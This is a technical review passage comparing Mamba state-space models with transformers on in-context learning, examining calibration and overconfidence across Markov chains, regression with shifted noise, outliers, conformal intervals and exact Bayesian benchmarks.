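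### Add-constant smoothing in a one-layer Mamba

The ideal forecast for these chains is Laplace smoothing, also called add-constant smoothing. For a chain with $S$ states, it becomes

$$q^{*}(j) = \frac{n_j + \beta}{n + S\beta},$$

where $n$ counts the earlier moves out of the current state and $n_j$ those to state $j$.

If a two-state chain has made three transitions from its current state, all to state 0, the observed frequency of state 0 is 3/3, or 100%, but the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. If every transition probability is equally likely beforehand, state 0 does come next in 80% of chains with this record. A model that predicted the observed frequency would have a signed gap of +0.2 on such contexts, and its log loss would be infinite the first time state 1 came next.

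The added constant matters less as evidence accumulates. In a two-state chain, the forecast for state 0 is 50% with no earlier moves and 31/32, or 97%, after 30 moves to state 0 and none to state 1. The forecast is lower when the chain has more states. In a ten-state chain, three moves out of three to the same state give a forecast of only 4/13, or 31%.

Bondaschi and colleagues found that a single-layer Mamba-2 model learns this rule. Its forecasts followed the rule closely throughout a fixed test sequence. A two-layer transformer followed it less closely, and a one-layer transformer failed to follow it. So a state-space layer can make less confident forecasts when there is little evidence, at least on chains from the distribution it was trained on.

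They also measured the loss gap, which is the difference between a model's log loss and the ideal predictor's. The gap limits how overconfident a model can be on average, because with two possible outcomes, the average distance between the model's forecast and the ideal one is at most $\sqrt{\text{gap}/2}$, with the gap in nats. A gap of 0.005 would allow an average error of at most 5 percentage points. Mamba had a smaller gap than the transformers whether the next state depended on one previous state or on several.

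I would be wrong to read this as a verdict on the two families.

The transformers were tiny, with one attention head and embeddings of at most 32 numbers. Bondaschi and colleagues also stress that they did not set out to compare architectures. "Less closely" doesn't specify the direction of the transformer's errors, which could have been towards too much confidence or too little.

### What convolution contributes

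Mamba relies heavily on its short convolution here, which lets moves, such as 0 to 1, enter the state instead of single symbols. The trained model sets its decay factor $a_t$ close to 1, so the state adds up the moves. The read-out depends on the current symbol. If that symbol is 0, moves that started from 1 contribute almost nothing. The remaining terms supply the constant $\beta$, and the final step turns the smoothed counts into probabilities. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a simplified Mamba can reproduce the formula exactly this way when the next symbol depends only on the current one.

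Two short sequences show what goes wrong without the convolution:

| Sequence | Number of 0s and 1s | Moves out of 0 | Ideal chance of 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 4 and 3 | three to 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 4 and 3 | two to 0, one to 1 | 2/5 = 40% |

A single layer that adds up symbols one at a time, without decay, ends in the same state after both sequences, so it must give both the same forecast. That forecast will be at least 20 points off for one of them.

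A one-layer Mamba without convolution failed at every width tried. Its loss gap was 0.11 with a width of 10 and 0.14 with a width of 1,000. A second layer solved the problem. Adding convolution to the queries, keys and values of a one-layer transformer also solved it. The one-layer Mamba's advantage over the one-layer transformer therefore seems to come from convolution rather than the recurrent state. A two-layer transformer doesn't need convolution because it can form a statistical induction head.

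The advantage may not carry over to large models. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, removing convolution raised the perplexity of a small Mamba-2 model by 11%, but raised that of a 12-layer model only from 21.38 to 21.46. Bondaschi and colleagues suggest that other layers take over the role of convolution in deeper networks.

The tally also becomes expensive when the next state depends on many previous ones. With two symbols and a dependence on the last $k$, there are $2^k$ contexts to count. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that any recurrent model whose forecasts stay within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal needs a state of at least

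$$2^k(1 - 3\varepsilon)\log_2(1/\varepsilon) \text{ bits}.$$

For forecasts within 5 points, that is about 3,800 bits at $k = 10$ and 3.9 million at $k = 20$. For transformers, the paper cites a three-layer construction whose width grows only linearly with $k$. A state-space model whose state is too small must make errors on such chains, but the proof does not show that these errors tend towards overconfidence.

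### Chains outside the training range

Bondaschi and colleagues also ran one test of Mamba alone with a changed task distribution. The probabilities that defined each chain lay between 0 and 0.5 in training and between 0.5 and 1 in testing. The table gives the absolute difference between Mamba's forecast and the add-constant forecast on a fixed test sequence.

| Position in the sequence | Difference in probability |
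|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 |
| 50 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.007 |
| 300 | 0.001 |

The paper does not give the direction of these differences, but Mamba was more confident than the add-constant rule in the first case whichever direction it was. Before any moves have occurred, the rule's forecast is 0.5, so Mamba's must have been about 0.12 or 0.88. Both mean about 88% confidence in one outcome. Mamba was probably confident in the wrong outcome, because the outcome that was more common in training was less common in testing.

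That early overconfidence is expected, since a model with no context can only rely on what was typical in training. The recovery is more interesting because a predictor ideal for the training range would never give the restricted transitions a probability above 0.5, however many it observed. Mamba's forecasts instead converged to the add-constant rule, so the model had learned something more general than its training data required.

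Bondaschi and colleagues attribute the recovery to add-constant smoothing being close to the best possible rule for long sequences from any chain. That explains why the rule works outside the training range, but not why the network learned it in training. Counting moves may be easier for Mamba than representing a cut-off at 0.5. Without the same test on a transformer, we can't tell whether state-space models recover faster or slower than transformers.

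Mamba can also discard evidence when a task ends. In another experiment, a special symbol appeared with a 1% chance at each step, and a new chain began after it. The trained model set $a_t$ to 0 at the symbol, which erased the old counts, and to 1 elsewhere. If all 40 moves out of a state had gone to state 0, the ideal forecast that the next move would also go there would drop from 41/42 (98%) to 50% after the switch. A model that kept the old counts would be badly overconfident on the new chain. However, the symbol marks each change in this experiment, and it is harder to recognise an unmarked change from surprising data.

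### Comparisons that report accuracy or error

*On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) comes close to the missing pool experiment.

The 2026 filtering study trained a state-space model and a GPT-2-style transformer on trajectories from 10,000 randomly sampled systems, then tested both on 10,000 unseen ones. The two models had similar prediction errors up to the training length of 30 steps. Between 30 and 50 steps, the transformer's error rose clearly while the state-space model's stayed fairly stable. With so many training systems, both models may have memorised little, and prediction error does not measure how certain they were.

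*Is Attention Required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) tested thirteen architectures, including Mamba and two transformer designs, GPT-2 and Llama 2. In one task, associative recall, each prompt lists keys with randomly assigned values, and the model must give the value of one key, so every prompt contains a new task of a familiar type. Mamba and both transformers were among the best performers at 31 examples, the longest prompts in training. On longer prompts, Mamba stayed nearly perfect at first, then got worse as the number of examples grew.

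Their image experiment is more relevant to overconfidence because it gave the models a chance to memorise. The models had to label handwritten characters, and each kind of character kept the same label throughout training. In some prompts, which the researchers call *bursty*, the character to be labelled also appeared three times with its label. A model could solve these prompts either by remembering labels or by reading them from the context. The test used two kinds of character that were absent from training and gave them arbitrary labels, so a model could solve it only by reading the labels from the context.

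| Share of bursty prompts in training | Architectures that learned from context, on average over runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 50% | Mainly Llama 2 and Hyena, a convolutional alternative to attention |
| 90% | Also GPT-2, Mamba, H3 and RWKV |
| 100% | RetNet, S4 and the older recurrent and convolutional networks still mostly memorised |

Results varied among both state-space models and attention models. Mamba needed about the same share of bursty prompts as GPT-2 to learn from context, whereas S4, an earlier state-space model, mostly memorised even when every prompt was bursty. Llama 2 and GPT-2 both use attention but also differed, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is because they encode position differently. Nearly all the architectures learned from context in their best runs, so training settings mattered too. Because every run reached near-perfect training accuracy, that measure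 could not predict failure on the new characters. Lee and colleagues did not record whether the memorising models were confident in their wrong labels.

*In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (2025) tests models on unfamiliar rules. It gives a model a list of possible rules, followed by examples, and asks which rule produced them. Mamba and the transformer were both 100% accurate with familiar sets of rules and about 80–90% accurate with unfamiliar ones, where Mamba was slightly ahead. Two older recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, did no better than guessing among eight rules.

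Mamba was slightly more accurate than the transformer, but the comparison gives only accuracy, so it doesn't show which model was more overconfident. If Mamba were right 90% of the time with a hypothetical confidence of 99%, and the transformer 85% of the time with a hypothetical confidence of 88%, Mamba would have the larger signed gap, at +0.09 against +0.03.

Other tasks separate the families more sharply, with each failing at a task the other can learn. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), the transformer failed to learn sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of a few hidden positions are switched on. Mamba learned it but failed a version of associative recall in which the keys and values are vectors. A hybrid of the two succeeded at every task. A model can fail to learn a task without being overconfident on it. For example, a model that fails at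 parity is right half the time, so it would still be calibrated if it gave each answer a probability of 50%.

The ranking can also change with training. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, measured how much in-context examples improved pretrained language models. Mamba improved 38% as much as comparable transformers, and Mamba-2 improved 82% as much. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and responses, Mamba improved 81% as much and Mamba-2 132% as much. A comparison of one Mamba model with one transformer is therefore weak evidence about the two families in general.

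Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal confidence. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu found that transformer, state-space and hybrid language models can perform similarly on in-context tasks while using different internal mechanisms. Such models could assign different probabilities to the same answers.

### Gating and the pull towards memorised answers

The best argument that state-space models might be more overconfident concerns gating, the mechanism that controls how quickly the state forgets. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Importance of Gating* that strong gating leads these models to memorise first and learn from context later, if at all, even when their memory is large enough for the task.

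The task uses a fixed set of $P$ points, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Every prompt lists some of the points with their labels, but each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. The model must give the label of one listed point as it appears in that prompt. Remembering the fixed labels gives an accuracy of $1 - \varepsilon$, while reading the label from the prompt gives 100%.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a model that has only memorised the labels is right 90% of the time. Log loss is lowest at 90% confidence, so the model can look perfectly calibrated during training. If a new task assigns random labels to the same points, the model is still 90% confident but right only half the time, a signed gap of +0.4. A model that reads the labels from the prompt avoids this overconfidence.

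To work out which solution develops first, Tong and colleagues analyse a simplified one-layer Mamba. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the relevant example that survives in the state until the question arrives. At the start of training, the signal for reading the prompt grows faster than the signal for memorising by a factor of

$$\frac{P\alpha^2}{(1 - 2\varepsilon)(1 + \alpha)^2}.$$

With 100 points and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, reading and memorising grow equally fast when $\alpha$ is about 0.1. If the state keeps 90% of its contents at each step, $\alpha$ is 0.35 when the relevant example is 10 steps back, and reading grows about eight times as fast as memorising. At 30 steps back, $\alpha$ is 0.04 and reading grows about a fifth as fast as memorising.

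The simplified model eventually learns to use the prompt, but the delay grows roughly as $1/(\alpha \log(1/\alpha))$. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes it about seven times longer. A model whose training stops during this delay would apply its memorised answers to new tasks with the same confidence.

This fits with the results on fresh Markov chains, where Mamba had no fixed answers to memorise and learned to keep nearly all of its state. When training does contain fixed answers, strong initial gating could prevent Mamba from learning to rely on the context, which is more reliable. But weak gating lets irrelevant examples accumulate in the state, and in long prompts these can obscure the relevant one.

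Tong and colleagues also tested the idea on pretrained Mamba models, which they fine-tuned to call software tools listed in the prompt. Changing the gating before fine-tuning raised or lowered the hallucination rate, and making the gating weaker than it was after pretraining could improve performance. Gating therefore affects errors in pretrained models as well as in the simplified model, although the hallucination rate does not measure how much probability a model gave its wrong answers.

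Transformers also memorise when the task pool is small, so memorisation in Mamba does not by itself show that gating makes it worse than a transformer. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports that, among language models matched in size and training data, state-space models repeated false statements planted in the context less often than attention models did. This suggests that state-space models rely more on stored knowledge, which helps when the context is false but would hurt when the context correctly describes a new task.

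## Regression tasks with changed noise, inputs or outliers

In regression the answer is a number, so a model can report its confidence as a standard deviation around its prediction. If that standard deviation is too small, the model is overconfident. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained transformers to report both the prediction and the standard deviation, then tested them at noise levels far outside the training range. The Mamba studies discussed below measure only error, so they can show whether Mamba's predictions stay accurate after a shift but not whether Mamba becomes overconfident.

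### A transformer that reports its own uncertainty

Each task has the form $y = w \cdot x + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $x$ contains eight numbers, $w$ holds the task's eight weights, $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. The transformer reads up to 100 examples and outputs a prediction $\hat y$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. Liu and colleagues trained it to minimise

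$$\ell = \log \hat\sigma + \frac{(y - \hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is log loss for a normal distribution. The first term increases with $\hat\sigma$, and the second increases with the size of the errors relative to $\hat\sigma$. The average loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error. Overconfidence raises the average loss more than underconfidence by the same factor. If the errors have a standard deviation of 4, reporting 2 adds 0.81 nats and reporting 8 adds 0.32.

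The best $\hat\sigma^2$ combines epistemic uncertainty about $w$ with the noise. In these tasks, the weights vary around a known mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. Before any examples, uncertainty about the weights contributes $8\sigma^2$ to the variance on average and the noise contributes $\sigma^2$, so eight-ninths of the variance is epistemic. After 100 examples, the epistemic share is less than a tenth.

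The researchers set each training task's noise level by drawing $1/\sigma^2$ from a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 20. As a result, $\sigma$ averages about 1 and falls between about 0.82 and 1.28 in 95% of tasks. One task pool held 4,096 pairs of $w$ and $\sigma$, and another held 65,536. Training used 12.8 million sequences, each with fresh examples, so a task from the small pool appeared about 3,100 times and a task from the large pool about 195 times.

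On unseen tasks with familiar noise levels, both networks' predictions and reported uncertainty were close to those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, and the network with the larger pool came closer. Liu and colleagues then changed the noise distribution in three ways. The last column of the table gives the actual coverage that nominal 95% intervals would have if a model kept reporting a noise level of 1 and its predictions were otherwise as good as possible.

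| Shift | Gamma parameters | Typical $\sigma$ | Coverage if the model reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 and 20 | 0.5 | Over 99.9% |
| Medium | 100 and 400 | 2 | 67% |
| Large | 100 and 1,600 | 4 | 38% |

Coverage depends on the ratio of the reported standard deviation to the true one. Suppose a model reports a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is 4. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 on either side of the prediction, which is only 0.98 true standard deviations. If the target is normally distributed around the prediction, it falls inside this interval about 67% of the time instead of 95%.

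Under the large shift, the small-pool network's average reported uncertainty followed the curve for ordinary training noise instead of rising towards 4. This is a direct measurement of overconfidence in a model with no state-space layers. With more training tasks, the reported uncertainty moved towards the Bayes predictor's, which is consistent with the effect of pool size on discrete tasks. The networks also departed further from the Bayes predictor as the shift grew.

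The spread of the weights also grows with $\sigma$, so a task with $\sigma = 4$ tends to have weights far outside the training range as well as more noise. The results don't separate these two causes. As with the coins, a model can also be underconfident, for example if it keeps reporting 1 when the noise has fallen to 0.5.

### Why a near-optimal training loss doesn't imply Bayesian inference

The Bayes predictor in this comparison also starts with the wrong prior, since it expects noise of about 1. It recovers because it keeps updating. After $n$ examples, its estimate of the noise variance is

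$$\frac{20 + R_n/2}{19 + n/2},$$

where $R_n$ is the total squared error of the examples, rescaled to allow for uncertainty about the weights. When the true $\sigma$ is 4, $R_n$ averages $16n$. Inserting that average gives a rough picture of the recovery:

| Examples seen | Estimated noise level | Actual coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 38% |
| 10 | 2.04 | 68% |
| 40 | 2.95 | 85% |
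| 100 | 3.45 | 91% |

Even exact Bayesian inference with the training prior is overconfident here, and it still falls short of 95% after 100 examples, but its estimate always moves towards the truth. The transformers behaved differently, most clearly with the small pool and the large shift. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trained transformer does not perform Bayesian inference under task shift.

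They argue that training constrains a network only on data like its training data. They prove that, with $n$ training sequences of length $T$ and a context window of $S$ examples, the trained transformer's loss exceeds that of the best possible transformer by at most the order of $\sqrt{\min\{S,T\}/(nT)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof requires bounded inputs and parameters. Because the loss includes $\hat\sigma$, the result covers confidence, but only on average over the training distribution, and two functions that agree on that distribution can give very different answers at $\sigma = 4$.

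The small-pool network also seems not to match the posterior predictive over its own pool of tasks, which supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion. A predictor that considered only those 4,096 tasks could never settle on a $\sigma$ of 4, because the noisiest of them would typically have a $\sigma$ of about 1.6. However, it would also have much larger errors on unseen tasks with ordinary noise, because even the closest task in the pool usually has noticeably different weights, whereas the small-pool network was close to optimal on those unseen tasks.

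More training may not help when the noise level changes. Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified one-layer transformer with linear attention and derive a case in which the loss on the training distribution keeps falling while the loss at a different noise level rises, either from the start or after an initial fall.

They also tested the reported uncertainty on changed inputs and prompt lengths. Varying the input scale between training sequences helped the transformer handle unfamiliar input distributions, including larger and rotated ones. To test length, they trained on prompts of up to 44 examples and tested on up to 100. A transformer without positional encoding, which marks each item's place in the sequence, stayed close to the Bayes-optimal uncertainty. With standard positional encoding, the uncertainty estimates became much worse beyond 44 examples. Randomly offsetting the positions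 during training largely fixed this, so the main problem was the unfamiliar position signals rather than the extra examples. Generalising to shorter prompts was harder. Even without positional encoding, a transformer trained only on prompts of 45 or more examples got worse below about 20.

### Mamba's errors on shifted inputs

The early evidence on Mamba comes from *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, which trained Mamba, a GPT-2-style transformer and S4 three times each on linear functions of 20 inputs. Each model had about 9.5 million parameters. Each training prompt held 40 examples, and the training inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. The tests used several other input distributions.

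With up to 40 examples, Mamba and the transformer both closely matched least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. S4 did much worse in every setting, perhaps because its dynamics cannot depend on the input. Training on inputs that varied equally in all directions made both Mamba and the transformer less robust.

Beyond 40 examples, Mamba got substantially worse in all three runs, while two of the three transformer runs hardly changed. The researchers also read out a prediction after each layer. With 160 examples, Mamba reached a good solution in its middle layers but lost it in later ones, which suggests that its state had not simply lost the information from the examples. The problem with longer inputs was specific to linear functions. On decision trees and small neural networks, both models kept improving past the training length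 of 100 examples.

These models output only a prediction and were trained on squared error, so the experiment can't be used to compare how confident Mamba and the transformer are. The linear tasks had no noise, so 20 examples normally determine all 20 weights, and an ideal model would then be certain of its predictions. A model whose errors grow beyond 40 examples would be overconfident if it reported that same certainty.

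### Outliers and the gate

*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* includes a regression task in which a fixed dummy input and answer replace 90% of the examples in a prompt. Mamba did better than the transformer on this task, but the transformer did better on another, where half the examples were outliers built from directions unrelated to the true weights. Training and test prompts came from the same distributions, so both results concern filtering out bad examples rather than distribution shift.

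*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses outliers that change between training and testing. Its main theorems cover binary classification rather than regression. Each input contains a relevant pattern, which determines its label, and an irrelevant one. Some examples in the prompt also contain an outlier pattern and have unreliable labels, but the query contains no outlier. For example, someone might poison a set of film reviews by labelling every review that mentions James Bond as positive.

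For a one-layer Mamba, the output before taking its sign is

$$F = \sum_i G_i\, s_i\, y_i, \qquad G_i = g_i \prod_{j > i} (1 - g_j).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, and $s_i$ measures how well the example matches the query. The gate $g_i$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the example enters the state. The product runs over everything after example $i$, including the query. Setting every $G_i$ to 1 gives a transformer with linear attention, which omits the softmax.

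Li and colleagues prove that training drives the gates of outlier examples towards 0. Among clean examples, the weight concentrates on those nearest the query. For example, if every clean gate is ½ and every outlier gate is 0, the four nearest clean examples hold 94% of the weight in a long prompt.

The guarantee is that the classification error on unseen tasks stays below a chosen $\epsilon$. It needs several conditions:

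- All patterns are orthogonal, and the training tasks cover the relevant patterns evenly.
- Each test outlier contains a combination of training outliers with a positive total weight, and is at least as strong as they were.
- The share of outliers in the test prompt, $\alpha$, is below $p_a l_{tr}/l_{ts}$, where $p_a$ is the share in training and $l_{tr}$ and $l_{ts}$ are the numbers of examples in training and test prompts.
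- The prompt holds enough clean examples, and the outliers are neither too numerous nor too strong.

With the right prompt lengths, the guarantee for Mamba holds even as $\alpha$ approaches 1, while the corresponding guarantee for linear attention requires $\alpha < 1/2$. These conditions are sufficient, so they don't prove that linear attention must fail above $1/2$, but it did fail there in simulations. Mamba's error stayed below 1% with nearly 80% outliers, although training prompts had only 60%.

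The advantage is over linear attention, however, and most transformers use softmax. Li and colleagues tested three-layer versions of all three models with outliers in half of the examples:

| Position of the outliers | Mamba | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the query | 99.7% | 93.7% | 99.4% |
| Random | 99.7% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| Closest to the query | 82.7% | 94.0% | 99.3% |

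Softmax attention was about as accurate as Mamba in the first two cases and much more accurate in the third. The position of outliers matters only if Mamba's gates don't close completely on them. If each gate stayed open by 0.1, for example, fifteen outliers in a row next to the query would take 79% of the weight, since $0.9^{15}$ is 0.21. Training on prompts of this kind raised Mamba's accuracy on them to 95.5%.

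The theorem concerns only error. Li and colleagues trained with hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - zF)$, where $z$ is the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss is zero once $F$ has the right sign and a size of at least 1, so minimizing it does not train the model to turn $F$ into a probability. A Mamba model that ignores outliers could still be overconfident on the remaining clean examples, particularly when it relies on only a few of them.

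### The claim that selective models are Bayes-optimal

A stronger claim for state-space models appears in Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*. Their tasks are sequences generated by a hidden state $z_t$ that evolves over time:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad x_t = C z_t + v_t,$$

where $w_t$ and $v_t$ are normal noise. The matrices $A$ and $C$ and the noise levels differ between tasks, and the model must predict the next observation.

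If these quantities are known, the best estimate of the hidden state comes from the Kalman filter, which corrects its previous estimate by a fraction of the latest prediction error. Writing $K_t$ for that fraction, called the gain, the update is

$$\hat z_t = (A - K_t C A)\,\hat z_{t-1} + K_t x_t.$$

This has the same form as a state-space layer, so such a layer can represent the filter. (Zhang and Xing write $A - K_t C$ for the first matrix, which drops a factor of $A$, but the corrected matrix fits the architecture equally well.)

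Their first theorem covers the harder case in which the model must infer the task from context. In this case, a selective state-space model's predictions converge to the posterior predictive mean as the number of training tasks and the context length go to infinity. The theorem assumes that the prior gives weight to every possible task, that the observations carry enough information about the hidden state, that the network is expressive enough, and that training finds the global optimum.

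The theorem depends mostly on these assumptions. As with log loss, the optimum is the same for every architecture, so a sufficiently expressive transformer trained to its global optimum would converge to the same predictions. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that state-space models have an advantage.

Zhang and Xing base their case for a state-space advantage on a second theorem, which covers observation noise that is strongly correlated over time. It compares the state-space model with predictors that wrongly treat the noise as independent, and shows that these predictors' relative disadvantage grows without bound as the correlation approaches perfect. In the paper's formulation, such a predictor returns a slightly shrunken average of all past observations. Zhang and Xing argue that transformers are predictors of this kind, but a transformer with positional encoding can give recent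 observations more weight. Their main experimental baseline was a single layer of linear attention without positional encoding. Its error levelled off above the optimum, while the state-space model's excess error fell close to zero. In a separate test on artificial text, a small Mamba predicted the next character more accurately than an ordinary one-layer transformer of similar size.

Neither theorem concerns confidence, because both use squared error, which depends only on the predicted mean. A Kalman filter also calculates a variance, but the training objective doesn't require the network to calculate or report one. Both theorems also assume that the test tasks come from the same prior as the training tasks, so they don't apply to noise levels that the prior excluded, where Liu and colleagues found their transformers overconfident.

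### Conformal intervals and their coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction produces intervals with guaranteed coverage without relying on the model's own uncertainty. It uses the model's errors on held-out examples with known answers, and it works with any model, including one that outputs only a single number.

Suppose a prompt contains 59 examples of a new regression task. The user keeps 40 as context and queries the model on each of the other 19 separately, with the same context each time. If $r$ is the largest of the 19 absolute errors, the interval for a new query is $\hat y \pm r$. When all 20 queries are interchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, so it is the largest with probability 1/20, and the interval covers the answer 95% of the time.

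With $m$ held-out examples and a target coverage of $1 - a$, the half-width $r$ is the $\lceil (m+1)(1-a) \rceil$-th smallest error. The context must stay fixed across these examples, because errors made while the prompt is still growing tend to be larger when the model has seen fewer examples, so they are not comparable with the error on the final query.

If a model reports standard deviations, the intervals can use them too, by first dividing each held-out error by its $\hat\sigma$. If the model always reports 2 when the true standard deviation is 4, these ratios are twice as large as they should be, and the resulting intervals are twice as wide as the model's own. Held-out examples from the new task thus correct this form of overconfidence. The correction works equally well for Mamba and for a transformer, although a less accurate model gets wider intervals.

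The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the held-out examples and the query must not change their joint distribution. A new task does not violate this condition if the held-out examples also come from that task. But if the user computes $r$ on training tasks with $\sigma = 1$ and applies it to a task with $\sigma = 4$, 95% intervals cover only about 38% of answers, even if the predictions are as good as possible.

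The condition can also fail within a single prompt. If the noise doubles between the held-out examples and the query, coverage falls to about 67%. If outliers affect the held-out examples but not the query, the intervals are usually too wide. In a time series such as Zhang and Xing's, the order of the observations carries information, so exchangeability generally fails even when the task stays the same. Where exchangeability holds, the 95% coverage is an average over queries, so coverage can still be much lower for unusual inputs on which the model makes larger errors.

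## Model uncertainty checked against exact Bayesian answers

For some artificial tasks, researchers can calculate the correct probability of every outcome at every step, so they can check a model's uncertainty directly instead of estimating it from right and wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues compared the predictive entropy of a transformer and of Mamba with that of the exact posterior predictive distribution on two tasks. The two models were about equally close to it on one task, and Mamba was closer on the other. However, the measure doesn't distinguish entropy that is too low from entropy that is too high, so it doesn't show which model was more overconfident.

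Every sequence used a freshly drawn task, so neither model had a fixed pool of tasks to memorise. The test tasks were all unseen but came from the training distribution.

### Two tasks with exact answers

The first task uses bijections, which are one-to-one mappings, from the numbers 1 to 20 onto themselves. Each sequence reveals a random bijection one pair at a time, and the model must predict the output for each new input. Since no two inputs share an output, every revealed pair rules out one answer, and the remaining answers are equally likely. After $k-1$ pairs, the correct entropy is

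$$H_k = \log_2(20 - k + 1).$$

With no pairs revealed, the correct entropy is 4.32 bits and the correct confidence is 5%. After ten pairs, these are 3.32 bits and 10%, and after eighteen pairs they are 1 bit and 50%. An overconfident model might, after ten pairs, put half its probability on one of the ten remaining outputs and spread the rest evenly over the other nine. Its entropy would be 2.59 bits, which is 0.74 bits too low, and it would be right 10% of the time with a confidence of 50%.

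There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such bijections. Each model trained for 150,000 steps with 64 sequences per step, so its training covered fewer than ten million of them.

The second task uses hidden Markov models. These move between states that an observer can't see and emit a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the hidden state. Each sequence had its own model with five hidden states and five symbols. The forward algorithm gives the exact probability $\alpha_t(s)$ of each hidden state $s$ after the symbols $o_1, \dots, o_t$, in two steps:

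$$m_t(s) = \sum_{r} \alpha_{t-1}(r)\, T_{r \to s}, \qquad \alpha_t(s) = \frac{m_t(s)\, E_s(o_t)}{\sum_{r} m_t(r)\, E_r(o_t)}.$$

Here $m_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ just before the symbol $o_t$ arrives, $T$ contains the transition probabilities, and $E$ contains the probability of each symbol in each state. For example, if a system has two hidden states, A and B, with a 90% chance of staying in its current state at each step, and the current probability of A is 80%, then the probability of A before the next symbol arrives is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If that symbol has probability 0.7 in state A and 0.2 in state B, seeing it raises the probability of A to (0.74 × 0.7)/(0.74 × 0.7 + 0.26 × 0.2), or 91%.

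A ten-token header on each sequence encodes $T$ and $E$, so the model is given the new task's rules and has to infer only the hidden state. This makes the task weaker evidence about overconfidence on unseen tasks than the bijections, where the model has to infer the mapping from examples.

### Results for four architectures

Agarwal and colleagues also trained an LSTM and an MLP, a plain feed-forward network that receives the whole context as one long input. The last column of the table shows results for a third task, associative recall, which is the same kind of lookup that Lee and colleagues tested. The models for that task were smaller, with about 600,000 parameters each.

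| Model | Parameters in the first two tasks | Entropy error, bijections (bits) | Entropy error, hidden Markov models (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.7 million | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 3.8 million | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 4.8 million | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | about 2.7 million | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

Mamba and the transformer both came close to the correct level of uncertainty on unseen tasks from the training distribution. For a two-way forecast of 80%, an entropy error of 0.024 bits corresponds to about one percentage point of probability, and 0.049 bits to about two.

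Mamba's lead on hidden Markov models may not reflect its architecture. A separately optimised transformer with 2.68 million parameters reached an error of 0.000075 bits on the same task, about 650 times smaller than the 0.049 bits for the transformer in the table. Agarwal and colleagues describe the table's transformer as smaller, but they give its size as 2.7 million parameters, so size can't explain the difference. They don't report a similarly optimised Mamba. The Mamba in the table also had about 40% more parameters than the transformer there, and its error had a standard deviation of 0.009 bits across training runs.

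Zhang and Xing's test on artificial text provides some independent support for a Mamba advantage on this kind of task. The text came from hidden Markov models with 50 hidden states and 100 characters, and the models had to infer the probabilities from context. Mamba stayed accurate in contexts longer than 200 characters, while the transformer's accuracy peaked and then fell. However, the test measured accuracy, not confidence.

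### The direction of the errors

Even on bijections, the published averages don't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The correct forecast is uniform over the unused outputs, which gives the highest possible entropy over them, so any error confined to those outputs makes the model overconfident. But a model can also give some probability to outputs that the context has already ruled out, which raises its entropy. With ten outputs used and ten remaining, spreading 0.1% of the probability over the used ones adds 0.011 bits, which is more than the error of either main family.

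For hidden Markov models, the correct forecast is rarely uniform, and errors in either direction are possible at every step.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the transformer's full distributions. On hidden Markov models, they report a mean KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a mean total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same predictions, because the inequality that limited the average error on Markov chains allows a mean distance of at most 0.0074 for a mean divergence of 0.00011 nats.

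Other figures differ between the text and the table:

- The transformer's error on bijections is 0.003 bits in one place and 0.007 in another.
- Mamba's error on hidden Markov models is 0.027 or 0.024 bits, and the LSTM's is 0.416 or 0.411.
- The recall task has either 16 or 64 pairs. The stated sequence length, 137 tokens, fits 64 two-token pairs better.

These differences don't change how the models rank on the hidden Markov task, but they make comparisons unreliable when the gap is a few thousandths of a bit, as it is on bijections. The paper describes the target of the hidden Markov task both as the hidden state and as the next symbol, and the correct entropy depends on which one the model predicts.

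### Accumulation, transport and retrieval

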